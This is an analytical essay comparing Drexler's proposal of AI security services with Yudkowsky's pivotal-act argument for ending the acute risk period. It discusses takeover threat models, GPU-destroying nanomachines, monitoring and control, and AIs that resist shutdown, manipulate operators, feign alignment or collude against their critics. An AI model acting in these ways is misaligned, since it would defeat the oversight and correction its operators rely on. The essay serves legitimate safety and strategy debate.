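# Stabilizing the world with AI services, compared with the pivotal act argument

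## The period of danger and two proposals for ending it

In writing on AI safety, the acute risk period is the time when some actor could build an AI able to cause human extinction and nothing reliably prevents it. The actor might be a company, a government or, as computing gets cheaper, a fairly small group. Writers who take the danger seriously tend to agree that the period has to end, but disagree about how.

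Much of that disagreement centers on two proposals. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for early work on nanotechnology, wants defenders to build up AI security services until no rogue system could succeed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, holds that only a single decisive act would stop every other project in time, and that the AI performing it would have to be powerful enough to be dangerous itself. Drexler's proposal sounds milder, but it may turn out to be the same decisive act carried out by more machines over more years.

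### Agents and services

The two proposals start from different pictures of advanced AI. Yudkowsky has in mind an AGI agent, a single system that pursues its own goals in the world over long periods. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning competence across roughly the whole range of human mental work. Such an agent would be most like an entrepreneur. If it were told to make money and given a bank account and free use of the internet, it would decide for itself what to learn, whom to hire and when to change plans, and it would never finish the job. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2018) gives nearly this example, a money-maximizer operating online with no checks on it, as a source of "nasty scenarios".

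An AI service performs a bounded task for a user, with limited resources and time. Drexler's usual example is machine translation, where the job ends once the sentence is translated. A very good translator would have to know a great deal, including chemistry for chemistry books and human motives for almost anything. Its knowledge could be superintelligent, far beyond any human expert's, without the system having any plans for the world.

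In Drexler's account, a service can also be an agent. A self-driving car plans and makes decisions, and he is willing to call it an agent, but it is also a service because its task ends with the trip. People worry about the AGI agent because of its scope. *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, an essay on which systems are worth fearing, describes such agents as strategically aware planners with long horizons and a very broad range of vastly superhuman abilities. It also suggests that large numbers of fast AI agents, each only somewhat smarter than a human, might deliver many of the same benefits more safely.

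Drexler made a larger claim in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the book-length report that followed the talk. He argued that a wide enough set of AI services, including the service of developing new services, would amount to general intelligence with no AGI agent at the center. He called this model comprehensive AI services.

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its operators intend, roughly as Soares (2017) framed it in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. Misalignment makes an AI translator produce bad translations, but it could lead an AGI agent much smarter than its operators to gather resources and resist being switched off, leaving them no chance to try again.

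As of December 2026, the leading models already work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their developers do not yet fully control them. Most of what these agents do is still bounded work in Drexler's sense, though the bounds are looser than a translator's. Four years after his report came out, Drexler judged in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* that his model fit reality "quite well", even though language models had diverged far from what he anticipated. In a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that superintelligence is probably only a few years away.

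### Where the phrase comes from

The idea of a period of danger goes back at least to Dewey (2015). *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* considered a future in which every AI project carries some risk of a fast takeoff, a rise in ability too quick for people to respond to. The chance of human survival would then fall exponentially until something ended the period of risk.

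If each project has the same independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of surviving *n* projects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative *p* of 5 percent, the chance of survival is 36 percent after twenty projects and about half of one percent after a hundred. Cutting *p* to 1 percent raises the chance of surviving a hundred projects to 37 percent, but it still falls toward zero as projects continue. It levels off above zero only if dangerous projects stop, or if the risk per project keeps falling fast enough that the risks of all future projects add up to a finite sum. Yudkowsky's decisive act is meant to stop *n* from growing, while Drexler's services are mostly meant to lower *p* and keep it low.

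Dewey found four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the risk: international coordination, a sovereign AI (one that acts on its own authority), a human project empowered by AI, and some other decisive technological advantage. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) listed Dewey's paper among writings related to MIRI's own forthcoming account of the strategic landscape. Later that year, in December, a fundraising post used the phrase "acute risk period", which is at least an early use of it.

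In that post MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future, working out at each step what would most likely have come before it. A good future requires a stable period in which people can improve their judgment and solve alignment in full. A stable period requires an end to the acute risk, because people will probably make catastrophic mistakes if they make irreversible choices under severe time pressure. Ending the risk requires some technology, and MIRI thought the most likely way to get it soon enough was to have AGI systems carry out a small set of specific science and engineering tasks. The developers would give those systems only the capabilities they needed for these tasks. They would also need tight secrecy, trustworthy command, a long enough lead over their rivals to spend time on safety, and a detailed understanding of what their system was computing, which means choosing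 designs that people can understand. MIRI believed no existing project met all its conditions.

Some readers took this for a plan by MIRI to build AGI. A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, explained that the outline described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things had gone well. The post also corrected readers who had taken "minimal" as permission to do as little safety work as possible.

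The outline separates ending the danger from deciding what the future should be like. An AI that buys time does not have to govern anyone or understand human values in general. The outline is also closer to Drexler's view than the later debate suggests, because a system that does a few engineering tasks, with no more ability than they require, looks much like a service. MIRI and Drexler disagree about what comes first. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the acute risk period. Drexler expects superintelligent services to arrive, or at least to be readily available, before superintelligent agents do, so defenders would already have them when the first dangerous agent appears.

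### The two proposals

Drexler's goal is what he calls an AI-stable world, one whose security services hold even against hostile superintelligent agents. Defenders would use advanced AI to anticipate how an attacker might try to seize power, deploy systems with far more resources than any such attacker could command, and monitor the physical means of doing great harm. People would still choose the strategy, at a human pace, from options that AI systems prepared. Drexler does not require anyone to solve alignment for an AGI agent first, and he allows that someone may build a hostile one. His sketch does require the defenses to be working before that threat arrives.

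Yudkowsky's proposal starts from the race between developers. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he argues that two years after the leading actor gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too, so restraint by the leader only delays the disaster. He concludes that while only one or a few actors have AGI, someone must use it for a task large enough to prevent the rest from building an unaligned one. This is usually called a pivotal act, an action that decisively raises the chance of a good long-term outcome. A glossary page on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this argument has taken place, restricts the term so that authors cannot stretch it to cover anything mildly useful. Yudkowsky's stock example is burning every GPU, the type of chip that AI runs on. He uses it as a slightly exaggerated measure of how much power the real act would take, and does not advocate it.

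### Too weak to help or too strong to be safe

Building defenses may not be a safer alternative to the decisive act. Defensive systems strong enough to stop the next dangerous AI may be as dangerous as the agent they replace, and weaker systems would not stop it.

Weak AI systems can be useful, profitable and perfectly safe without reducing the danger. The page on LessWrong gives Google Maps as an example of an AI that is absolutely safe and of no use for a pivotal act. It also points out that selling voice assistants does nothing to prevent someone from building general AI later, in response to the argument that companies will build the voice assistants customers want and leave general AI alone. The page compares AI research to dealing from a deck in which a few aces stand for superintelligences, and dealing any number of ordinary cards leaves the aces in the deck. Yudkowsky makes the point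 more bluntly in *AGI Ruin*, writing that a sponge is very safe too, but building one will not stop a rival lab from destroying the world six months later.

To stop that lab, the defenders need a system that can outdo people who are actively resisting, who are about as able as the defenders and who may have advanced AI themselves. Yudkowsky concludes that no such system is passively safe, meaning too weak to do great harm whatever it is aiming at. He compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its designers got certain properties right and its operators maintain them. On this view, dividing the work among many services changes little, because services that can together shut down any AI project on Earth can also do much else.

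Yudkowsky supports his claim that nothing lies between too weak and too strong with a general argument about power and with the fact that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and not found one. This is a reason to doubt any particular candidate, but it doesn't prove the claim. Drexler answers that raw ability is the wrong thing to measure. He distinguishes a supercapability, an ability enormous by today's standards, from a superpower, an ability that no rival can match. A superintelligent agent in a world already full of superintelligent defenses would have many supercapabilities and perhaps no superpowers. The same would be true of any single defensive service that went wrong, provided that the others did not fail along with it or come under one controller. The main question between the two sides is whether that condition would hold.

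Drexler's model also makes the first half of the dilemma worse. He accepts that comprehensive AI services could include building AGI agents unless someone imposes limits, and that they could empower people with bad intentions. Selling these services widely before defenses are ready would make it easier to cause the harm those defenses are meant to prevent.

### Six questions for any plan

Both proposals can be made to sound sensible in general terms, but they are harder to defend when someone has to specify who does what to whom. A concrete plan of either kind has to answer six questions.

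1. What must it prevent, and for how long? Yudkowsky wants to prevent rivals from building an unaligned AGI at all. Drexler would let hostile agents exist and deny them the means of taking over, which is a different job and one that never ends. In MIRI's 2017 outline the protection has to last until people have solved alignment in full, and the outline puts no number on that.

2. Who acts? MIRI left room for anything from a small Silicon Valley startup to a large multinational collaboration. Drexler considers his model compatible with both scattered and highly centralized development. The word "services", then, does not reveal whether a thousand organizations are in charge or one.

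3. How capable must the AI be? Each extra ability is something more that the developers have to align and another place where the system can fail. Finding errors in software and hunting down every advanced chip on Earth are very far apart on this scale, and a plan that needs only the first has largely escaped Yudkowsky's objection, if it really does end the danger.

4. Who must consent, and whom would the plan coerce? Destroying chips coerces everyone who owns one. Drexler's security services would watch untrusted actors closely enough to put a ceiling on the harm they could do, and he concedes that crude versions might need strong interventions or tight limits on people's physical resources. He hopes for consent all the same. In his 2018 talk, Drexler argued that AI could expand production so much that, with a good distribution of the gains, nearly everyone would prefer the new arrangement,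 billionaires and the government of China included.

5. At which points can people correct mistakes? Yudkowsky traces nearly all the lethality of AGI to the need to succeed on the first critical try. Drexler would have AI systems play attacker and defender in simulation, with the physics biased in the attacker's favor, long before anyone relies on the result. That catches errors of design. It does less about entrenchment, a state in which nobody can any longer remove or overrule those who direct the security system, and Drexler lists the entrenchment of constitutional orders among the matters his sketch leaves open.

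6. What do rivals do when they learn of the plan? Drexler presses this hard against any attempt at world control. Such a plan contains the subtask of overthrowing the Chinese government, presumably at the first attempt, in the face of surveillance and AI of unknown quality. But a shield can frighten the neighbors as well. In a security dilemma, one side's defensive measures look like preparations for attack and so provoke the other. Drexler names the problem and wants services that are "genuinely defensive", yet he sets aside questions of human perception in order to describe the finished system. A rival government deciding whether to strike before the system is finished would have little except its perceptions to go on.

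## Destroying every AI chip: the argument for one decisive act

Yudkowsky wrote *AGI Ruin* (2022) as a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone, and he warned at the top that it was poorly organized. Most of the list concerns the technical difficulty of alignment. The case for a pivotal act is in points 3 to 9 and can be laid out as six premises.

1. Other actors catch up within about two years, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms.
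2. Restraint by the leaders only delays this. Even if every powerful actor held back in unison, weaker ones would get there later, unless progress in hardware and software both stopped completely across the whole Earth.
3. A passively safe system cannot stop the others.
4. Stopping rivals of roughly equal ability takes abilities that humans lack.
5. Such abilities generalize. The methods an AI finds for solving a very hard problem also solve problems that its developers would rather it left alone.
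6. So the developers have to run a system at a dangerous level of ability, and they have to align it on the first critical try, because a failure at that level kills the people who would have learned from it.

Yudkowsky therefore calls for a pivotal act while few actors have AGI. He would accept an AI without perfect values if it could carry out the act with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks even this is far out of reach. By a "dangerous level" of ability, he means, for example, an AI smart enough to design molecular machinery, get onto the internet without permission and pay a human to mix the ingredients. He illustrates how abilities generalize with the example of a system trained to drive red cars very well, which would also be able to drive blue ones.

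### What burning every GPU would take

Yudkowsky gave a fuller version of the GPU example in September 2021, in a text conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher. In this version, the AGI builds self-replicating, molecular-scale machines that spread through the open air, melt every GPU on Earth and do nothing else.

Much of the difficulty is in destroying nothing else. The machines would have to find GPUs in data centers and homes, distinguish them from the chips that run hospitals, leave people and bacteria unharmed, and not copy themselves out of control. The developers also couldn't practice by trying it for real because, as *AGI Ruin* points out, people would notice a thousand failed attempts to burn all GPUs.

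Because of these difficulties, Yudkowsky does not recommend burning the GPUs, and he calls it a "mild overestimate" of what the real act would need. He says he has another act in mind that would be easier to align but just as politically unacceptable, and he doesn't name it. The GPU example lets him discuss the scale of the task and still reassure anyone it horrifies. He adds that he can offer this reassurance only because the example is an overestimate. If burning the GPUs were the easiest act that would succeed, it would be the correct answer and he could not disown it.

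This is candid, but outsiders can't check the estimate, because "mild" describes the gap between the GPU example and an act that only Yudkowsky and perhaps a few others know about. If the easiest sufficient act were much easier than melting every GPU, most of the argument about dangerous levels of ability would lose its force.

Destroying every AI chip would also take longer than the word "act" suggests. Manufacturers would make new chips the following month, so the machines would have to keep melting them. Ordinary processors can do much of the same work more slowly. Chip designers could study how the machines identify AI chips and build one that escapes detection. The operators would then have to ban more kinds of chip, which would increasingly disrupt everything else that runs on computers. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* describes a later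 version of Yudkowsky's example in which the AI subtly alters all GPUs so that nobody can use them to create an AGI. That would do less damage, but someone would still have to stop people from making unaltered chips for as long as the danger lasted. Either way, the act becomes a permanent enforcement system, which is much closer to Drexler's security services than the contrast between the two proposals implies.

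### Fifty researchers at ten thousand times normal speed

LessWrong's glossary page uses "pivotal" only for actions that will still make a large positive difference a billion years later, and it includes an example that involves no destruction. In it, an AI can build molecular machines, but its developers have kept it from modeling human minds in any detail. They tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little simulation error as possible, and it finds a way to do so without simulating whole brains as test cases. The operators then upload fifty researchers, running a working copy of each one's brain on a computer at 10,000 times normal speed.

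The yield is easy to work out:

50 researchers × 10,000 years of thinking per calendar year = 500,000 researcher-years per calendar year

Each researcher would experience a year in about 53 minutes, and 2,500 years in three calendar months. Half a million ordinary researchers working for a year would supply the same total, but none of them could follow a line of thought for longer than that year, and some problems take decades of results that build on one another. The glossary page emphasizes this unhurried serial time, which the same fifty people would never get if they were racing the rest of the world at equal speed.

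The speedup would mainly help with mathematics, theory and checking arguments. If an experiment needs a training run that takes one day on outside computers, an uploaded researcher would experience a 27-year wait for the result. If people turn out to solve alignment by running large models and observing the results, 500,000 researcher-years would be a large overestimate of the useful work the uploads could do.

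Even with a full speed-up, the fifty researchers might fail to solve alignment, according to the glossary page, and nothing in the example stops a rival from building an unaligned AGI in the meantime. One variant addresses the rivals by running thousands of copies of good thinkers, who monitor the world's AI projects and intervene locally before anything dangerous happens. But this would turn the researchers into a police force that nobody outside could supervise, because they would do a year's work in under an hour.

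The example is also relevant to the premise that stopping others takes abilities humans lack. The uploaded researchers are faster than they were in the flesh but no cleverer, and the glossary page still lists their existence as pivotal. On this account, enough ordinary human-level thought can be decisive, and the dangerous step is building the scanner. Large numbers of fast AI agents might supply a similar amount of thought without a scanner. But a good copy of a trustworthy person starts out trustworthy, and nobody can yet say that of an AI agent.

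### The search for a weak pivotal act

*AGI Ruin* states that there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning acts that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out and that would still prevent the next AGI from destroying the world. Yudkowsky adds that there is no reason why one should exist. In the 2021 dialogues, Ngo kept proposing candidate tasks, and Yudkowsky explained why each would not suffice.

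Theorem proving was the best-received candidate. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI might become superhuman at formal proofs without acquiring goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky said that if a proof could save the world, building such a prover would immediately be the obvious line of research. If aliens promised to trade an aligned superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, a system that had memorized huge numbers of shallow proof patterns might be enough. He rejected the candidate because no such aliens exist and nobody knows of a theorem that would do their job. Later events have supported both men on this point. Ngo predicted in another of the dialogues that AI could do mathematics with the same sort of shallow thinking that had been enough for the board game Go. An older version of the glossary page listed a proof of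 the Riemann hypothesis among the events that would not be pivotal. Mathematicians got that proof, with AI, in November 2026, and the acute risk period did not end.

Yudkowsky thought passive data analysis failed for the same reason. He granted that an AI that only studies readings from a particle collider it neither built nor ran is safer than one that plans its own experiments, but he could not see how anyone could use it to stop a rival.

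Ngo's own favorite was alignment research. He suggested that AIs might make a breakthrough in alignment before they became good at seeking power. Yudkowsky thought this far too dangerous, because an AI that solves alignment has to write AI code and probably model human psychology in great detail. He considers both worse subjects for an untrusted AI to be expert in than the chemistry and engineering needed to design molecular machinery. The proposal is also circular, since an AI that people could trust to build an aligned AI would already have to be aligned.

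Yudkowsky argued that an AI would be no safer if it only wrote plans and left humans to carry them out. It makes no difference, he said, whether the AI sends a DNA sequence straight to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email. The danger, in his view, comes from the powerful search through possible futures needed to find a plan that is good enough to save the world and too hard for people to have thought of. Ngo proposed a better version, in which the planner considers only hypothetical situations and never tries to achieve anything itself. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be somewhat safer, but pointed out that anyone who gave it the actual world as its hypothetical would have the dangerous version, with no other change to the system.

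The proposal that came closest to surviving Yudkowsky's criticism was a narrow AI that designs molecular machines. It would build nanotechnology the way a beaver builds dams, through specialized skill, without ever learning enough about the wider world to understand or manipulate people. He answered "Perhaps, but not by default", and ranked it among the more plausible miracles that one could name in advance. The test case was AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. If designing nanomachines required only the kinds of thinking that protein folding had required, a later AlphaFold might do it just as safely. Yudkowsky did not believe this, because he thought nanotechnology would require new concepts that a system like AlphaFold has no mechanism for inventing.

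The remaining candidates were political. One was to monitor every potential AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could work together without each fearing that the other was secretly racing. Yudkowsky objected that governments would never accept strict enough monitoring, and that a version they would accept would fail once the know-how spread. He also said the AI would hardly do anything in this plan, and asked why, in that case, nobody had carried it out already. The second candidate was to give world leaders evidence and arguments alarming enough to make them restrict AI progress. Yudkowsky called this superhuman manipulation, about the worst subject in which to align an AI. He dismissed it too quickly, because a demonstration can persuade people by being true, and they can check it.

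This search was less thorough than the confidence of *AGI Ruin* suggests. Ngo said that his ideas about pivotal acts were not very specific and that he was quite uncertain about the geopolitics. Both men preferred to talk about how minds work, so they dropped the political options after a few lines. Yudkowsky's case against monitoring is a judgment about governments, so even if it is entirely right, it doesn't show what a weak AI can or cannot do.

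Yudkowsky's search for a weak pivotal act also has a gap. Such an act has to be something that people cannot do now and that a harmless machine could do later. He takes "cannot do" to mean that people could not figure out how, but many jobs are beyond people only because there are too few workers. Nobody employs enough skilled inspectors to check every important piece of software for flaws, or every order for synthetic DNA, and a machine no smarter than those inspectors could do the checking. Yudkowsky did say that he could think of nothing decisive to do with "somebody just barely smarter than a human", apart from building a fully aligned AI, but he was talking about one clever mind. Ngo never asked him about using a million competent ones. That might also fail, but it would have to be for a reason not given in the dialogues.

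### How fast the others catch up

In 2021 Yudkowsky guessed that the period when only a very few actors had AGI would last between three months and two years in the best case. Open-weight models provide one way to test this guess. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them, and no government or company can recall a copy.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score on an index built for comparing models over time. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights were released on November 4. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Short lags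 are not new. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its own.

Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks. It found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. This suggests that some of the apparent catching up comes from familiarity with the tests. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true gap would be longer than any of these comparisons show.

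Even the longest of these figures is well under two years. The premise does not depend on open weights, because other closed laboratories count as actors too. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that put several rivals within five points of the leader. The best model scored 58, Kimi scored 55, and one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 53.

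So the catch-up premise looks sound, and if anything Yudkowsky overestimated the leader's lead. But a follower that matches the leader's test scores three months later will also become able to destroy the world about three months later only if that ability tracks the scores. The leader might pull away once its AI does most of its research, and a three-month lag would then mean a much larger difference in ability. A developer might also decline to publish the weights of a model it considered catastrophic, which would prevent open copies but wouldn't affect closed rivals.

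A short lead makes a pivotal act harder to pull off. An actor with a three-month lead has to notice that it has AGI, align it on the first try, choose an act and carry it out before anyone else is ready. Stronger evidence that rivals would catch up quickly therefore makes the act less believable as a plan, even though the same evidence is supposed to show that the act is necessary.

### What a delay is worth

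Restraint almost certainly only delays the danger, but a delay can be enough. In its 2017 outline, MIRI asked for protection until people had solved alignment in full, which a long enough pause would provide. If AI would otherwise kill everyone within six months to two years, ten extra years would multiply the time left for alignment research by somewhere between five and twenty. Even a crude plan that needs no AI, such as destroying every chip factory on Earth, might provide those years, although it does not sound pivotal because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would run an AGI on old chips. Melting the GPUs is also a delay, which lasts as long as someone keeps the machines that melt them running.

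In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed how long governments could restrict AGI by controlling chips. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms had cut the hardware needed for a fixed result 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, a system that needed 44,000 chips at the start of the seven years would need 1,000 at the end. Yudkowsky accepted that great powers controlling all the AI training chips could keep AGI restricted for those seven years, if AGI were like a nuclear weapon. But after some deeper change in methods, they would have to control individual GPUs, which is much harder than watching a few factories.

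Yudkowsky did not think AGI was like a nuclear weapon. Uranium is not available in every country, enrichment stayed difficult, and the powers that had the bomb wanted no one else to get it. Nobody gets rich from a bomb, either. He compared AGI to a machine that produces more gold the further its owners turn it up, until it ignites the atmosphere at some unmarked setting. Ngo objected that nuclear power also produces wealth. Yudkowsky answered that reactors resemble narrow AI, because an owner gets more wealth by building more of them, not by turning one up toward an unmarked threshold.

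Ngo's better point was that a pessimist in the 1930s, told what nuclear weapons were, would have wrongly predicted that within thirty years of the first one people could build them in their back yards, and that governments were not competent enough to prevent it. Ngo admitted that he could not have refuted this at the time. Carl Shulman, who joined parts of the conversation, added that the ban on biological weapons had no means of verification and failed, while the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons had verification and worked. By this account, whether a treaty works depends a good deal on verification.

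Ngo and Yudkowsky also debated whether governments would act at all. They took the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union to avoid nuclear war, including the direct line between their leaders, as the best case on record. Yudkowsky's leading guess was that governments would not react to AGI in advance, much as they had not reacted to the mortgage crisis before 2007. He cited American regulators who had stopped hospitals from using their own Covid tests. Ngo replied that many countries had also imposed lockdowns of unprecedented severity, and Yudkowsky conceded that he had not foreseen them or even realized they were an option. The concession damages his argument more than he allowed, because a model of government that missed the most drastic peacetime measure in living memory is weak support for the claim that only a single actor with an AGI will ever act in time. Yudkowsky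 has since come to argue for a treaty to halt AI development.

### One chance to get it right

The last two premises concern the AI itself, and here the two sides disagree about what hard thinking involves. In the transcript by Ngo and Yudkowsky, Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the dialogues, compared a plan that forces history into a narrow band to a laser that refocuses in fog and steers around mirrors, because the plan has to keep correcting itself when circumstances change. In this comparison, human attempts to shut the AI down are more fog to get through, but the developers want something that overcomes every obstacle except the ones they put there.

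Ngo doubted that useful systems would have to be this coherent. People achieve a great deal despite being inconsistent and distractible, and he imagined AIs that do excellent science for a few hours or days but lose focus after a week. He asked whether training could yield a system that spends 99 percent of its effort on the problem and one percent on manipulating the humans who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that a designer of nanomachines that spends one percent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. He accepted limiting an AI's attention span as one of several sensible precautions, none of them sufficient, but asked what anyone would do with an intelligence weakened in that way.

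In the later dialogue, Yudkowsky considered whether a successor to the language model GPT-3 would produce correct and original science papers within a few years, and answered "largely nope". If one did, he thought, its developers had probably trained it past the point where shallow thinking kept it safe. He allowed that a machine might surprise him by doing science with 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. By late 2026, AI systems were doing original research in mathematics and computer science, and people could still recover from the systems' failures. This is evidence against his expectation about where the danger begins, and some evidence for Ngo's view that AI can do a good deal of valuable intellectual work before that point.

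Experience with recoverable failures does not refute the premise about the first critical try, which applies only above the threshold, wherever that is. Such experience helps if the later problems resemble the earlier ones, but *AGI Ruin* gives a reason to doubt that they will. Yudkowsky expects only very capable systems to deliberately look better aligned than they are. If this problem appears at a typical point for the problems of superintelligence, about half of them will first appear after it, when developers can no longer take good behavior at face value.

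### Two premises that Yudkowsky leaves unstated

If all six premises are true, they show that someone has to prevent a great deal, but not that a single actor must do it. Yudkowsky reaches that conclusion by ruling out governments, so it depends on his political forecast. A treaty, a joint project or a set of national laws with inspectors would each satisfy the premises if it worked. Acting alone also has political problems. In an online exchange about the GPU example, Yudkowsky admitted that even with alignment solved, he did not see how anyone would realistically get into a position to do it. He found it easiest to imagine Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, forming a closed-off team or making an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. But if a small state had just destroyed a huge amount of other people's property, larger states would be eager to seize the AGI and the people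 who ran it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has argued that merely intending such an act makes rivals more dangerous.

The other unstated premise is that defense fails unless nobody ever builds a dangerous AI. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* makes this explicit, describing the problem Yudkowsky set himself as ensuring that no one ever builds an unsafe AI. *AGI Ruin* treats the premise as obvious because Yudkowsky has already argued, earlier in the list, that a sufficiently capable mind with any reasonable channel to the world can do without human infrastructure. It could email DNA sequences to companies that turn them into proteins, bribe or persuade someone to mix the results, and build from there to machines that kill everyone at the same moment. If he is right, a single escaped system would be enough to kill everyone, so only total prevention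 would work.

But such an attack would take several steps, and most of them use equipment that other people own. Companies can screen DNA orders, and banks can look into payments. Governments and large firms will probably have far more computing power than whoever runs the rogue system, and their own AIs can work out what it is likely to try. Drexler's proposal in effect rejects the premise that one rogue system would be enough, and then prepares the defenses needed to make that premise false. Yudkowsky would reply that a superintelligence will find a route that nobody thought to guard, and no argument of this general kind can rule that out.

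An actor planning a pivotal act would see the 93-day gap as the time left before it has rivals all over the world. For defenders, the gap is a head start that recurs with each generation of models, during which they have better AI than anyone relying on downloaded weights. Three months is long enough to repair a lot of software but not to rebuild the world's laboratories. Defenders who need more time would have to start before the dangerous model exists.

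## Drexler's proposal for a world secured by AI services

Drexler wants defenders to start preparing long before anyone can build a hostile superintelligent agent, and to prepare so well that its arrival changes little. His case takes up only about five pages of the 2019 report, with supporting arguments in the surrounding sections. He presents those pages as an abstract sketch, "not a map of a road or a destination".

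Drexler wrote the report at Oxford, in an office next door to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the idea of a single AGI agent that outgrows human control. Drexler uses many of Bostrom's terms but reaches a different conclusion. Bostrom's agent takes over because nothing else in the world can match it, and Drexler asks what the same agent could do in a world that already had thousands of equally capable systems.

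### Why services might come first

AI research consists of many separate jobs, such as designing benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and laying out chips, and engineers can automate them one at a time. Drexler expects this to speed up AI research enormously without any system that rewrites itself. He expects superintelligent services before superintelligent agents because any technique good enough to produce a self-improving agent would first be useful for automating these jobs.

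In his review *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), Peter McCluskey noticed that Drexler had earlier made a similar change to his nanotechnology proposals. Drexler's early writing on nanotechnology imagined machines that copy themselves. After people began to worry about copies running out of control, he recommended factories in which no single machine could reproduce. His AI proposal likewise keeps recursive improvement but doesn't rely on a single system that improves itself.

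Drexler writes that services "will (or readily could)" precede agents. The parenthetical hedges his forecast with a weaker claim about what developers will be able to do, which would be true even if none of them did it. His security argument needs the forecast, because defenses have to be built before they can stop anyone.

### The four steps

The work begins with design contests in which a red team of AI systems looks for ways to seize power or do great harm by physical means, and a blue team designs measures to block them. The contests need superintelligent designers on both sides, a great deal of computing and good simulations of physics. According to Drexler, a thorough search would also require a working approximation to what Bostrom calls "technological completion", the point at which people have worked out everything that technology can do. Designs would be enough, so nobody has to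 build the weapons. But the requirement is severe, because the blue team won't block an attack that the red team hasn't imagined. The contests produce a catalog of attacks and, for each, the conditions under which a defense holds with plenty of margin.

Such a catalog would also be a manual for attackers, and the sketch leaves open who would keep it. The red team is another worry, because it would consist of AI systems that are as good as possible at planning to take over the world, and Yudkowsky considers the planner the dangerous part, whoever carries out the plan. Drexler would divide the design work into bounded tasks, have several systems propose competing solutions and have others look for flaws in them. He argues that all of them deceiving people together would require "peculiar and fragile preconditions". This argument is reasonable when the systems differ from one another and have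 no history together, since a critic gains nothing by covering for a proposer that it will never deal with again, but it is much weaker if the proposer and the critic are copies of one model.

Next, before the threat exists, defenders build and install what the blue team designed. They need factories, materials, computers, the results of the contests, and permission to install the equipment where it is needed. They get working security services with more physical and computing resources than they expect to need. Drexler connects this step with Bostrom's "differential technology development", which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

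Drexler says little about what the equipment would be, and his one existing example is software. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware), proved mathematically that its code does what its specification requires. Drexler cites this as evidence that "unhackable" guarantees are already practical. That claim is too strong, because the proof depends on assumptions about the hardware and doesn't cover all the programs that run on the kernel or the people who hold the passwords. He gives no comparable example for engineered viruses or swarms of drones.

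The third step is continuing surveillance of physical capabilities. Inspectors need access to sites and shipments, and they need the catalog of attacks to know what to look for. They can then work out an upper limit on the physical harm that each potentially untrustworthy actor could do. Looking for capabilities is much easier than looking for intentions. If inspectors know that a building has no DNA synthesizer and its owners have no way to get one, they can rule out some attacks without knowing the goals of the owners or their AI.

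Drexler asks for limits that are reliable but "not excessively conservative". Inspectors who assumed the worst about every garage would have to close most of them, but if they assumed too little, they would miss a dangerous one. The method also works only for attacks that require something detectable. If a dangerous machine can be built in a small room from common materials, inspectors need to be able to see inside such rooms.

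Finally, defenders use physical measures to stop the threats that surveillance finds, before those threats do serious harm. Defenders need the limits set by the inspectors, the blue team's designs and the authority to interfere with other people's property. Drexler wants them to adjust the measures to what people will accept in each situation, "conditioned on global effectiveness". This means choosing the most acceptable measures that still protect the whole world. If no measure that a particular country accepts would do that, the country gets one it doesn't accept.

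### How far unequal resources go

*Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers": improving intelligence, producing wealth, developing technology, planning strategy, hacking software and manipulating people. An agent has one of these only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler's distinction between superpowers and supercapabilities rests on this definition. An AI that could break into any computer of 2019 would have a supercapability, but if equally able systems had spent years repairing the world's software before it arrived, it might not be able to break into any computer.

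Drexler adds that people could give the defenders "arbitrarily large advantages in resources", including for gathering intelligence, planning and putting equipment in the field. Whether this is enough depends on how much more it costs to stop an attack than to mount one. Suppose that the defenders have a thousand times the attacker's resources and that each side can devote all of them to one kind of attack:

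the defense holds if (cost of stopping the attack) ÷ (cost of mounting it) < 1,000

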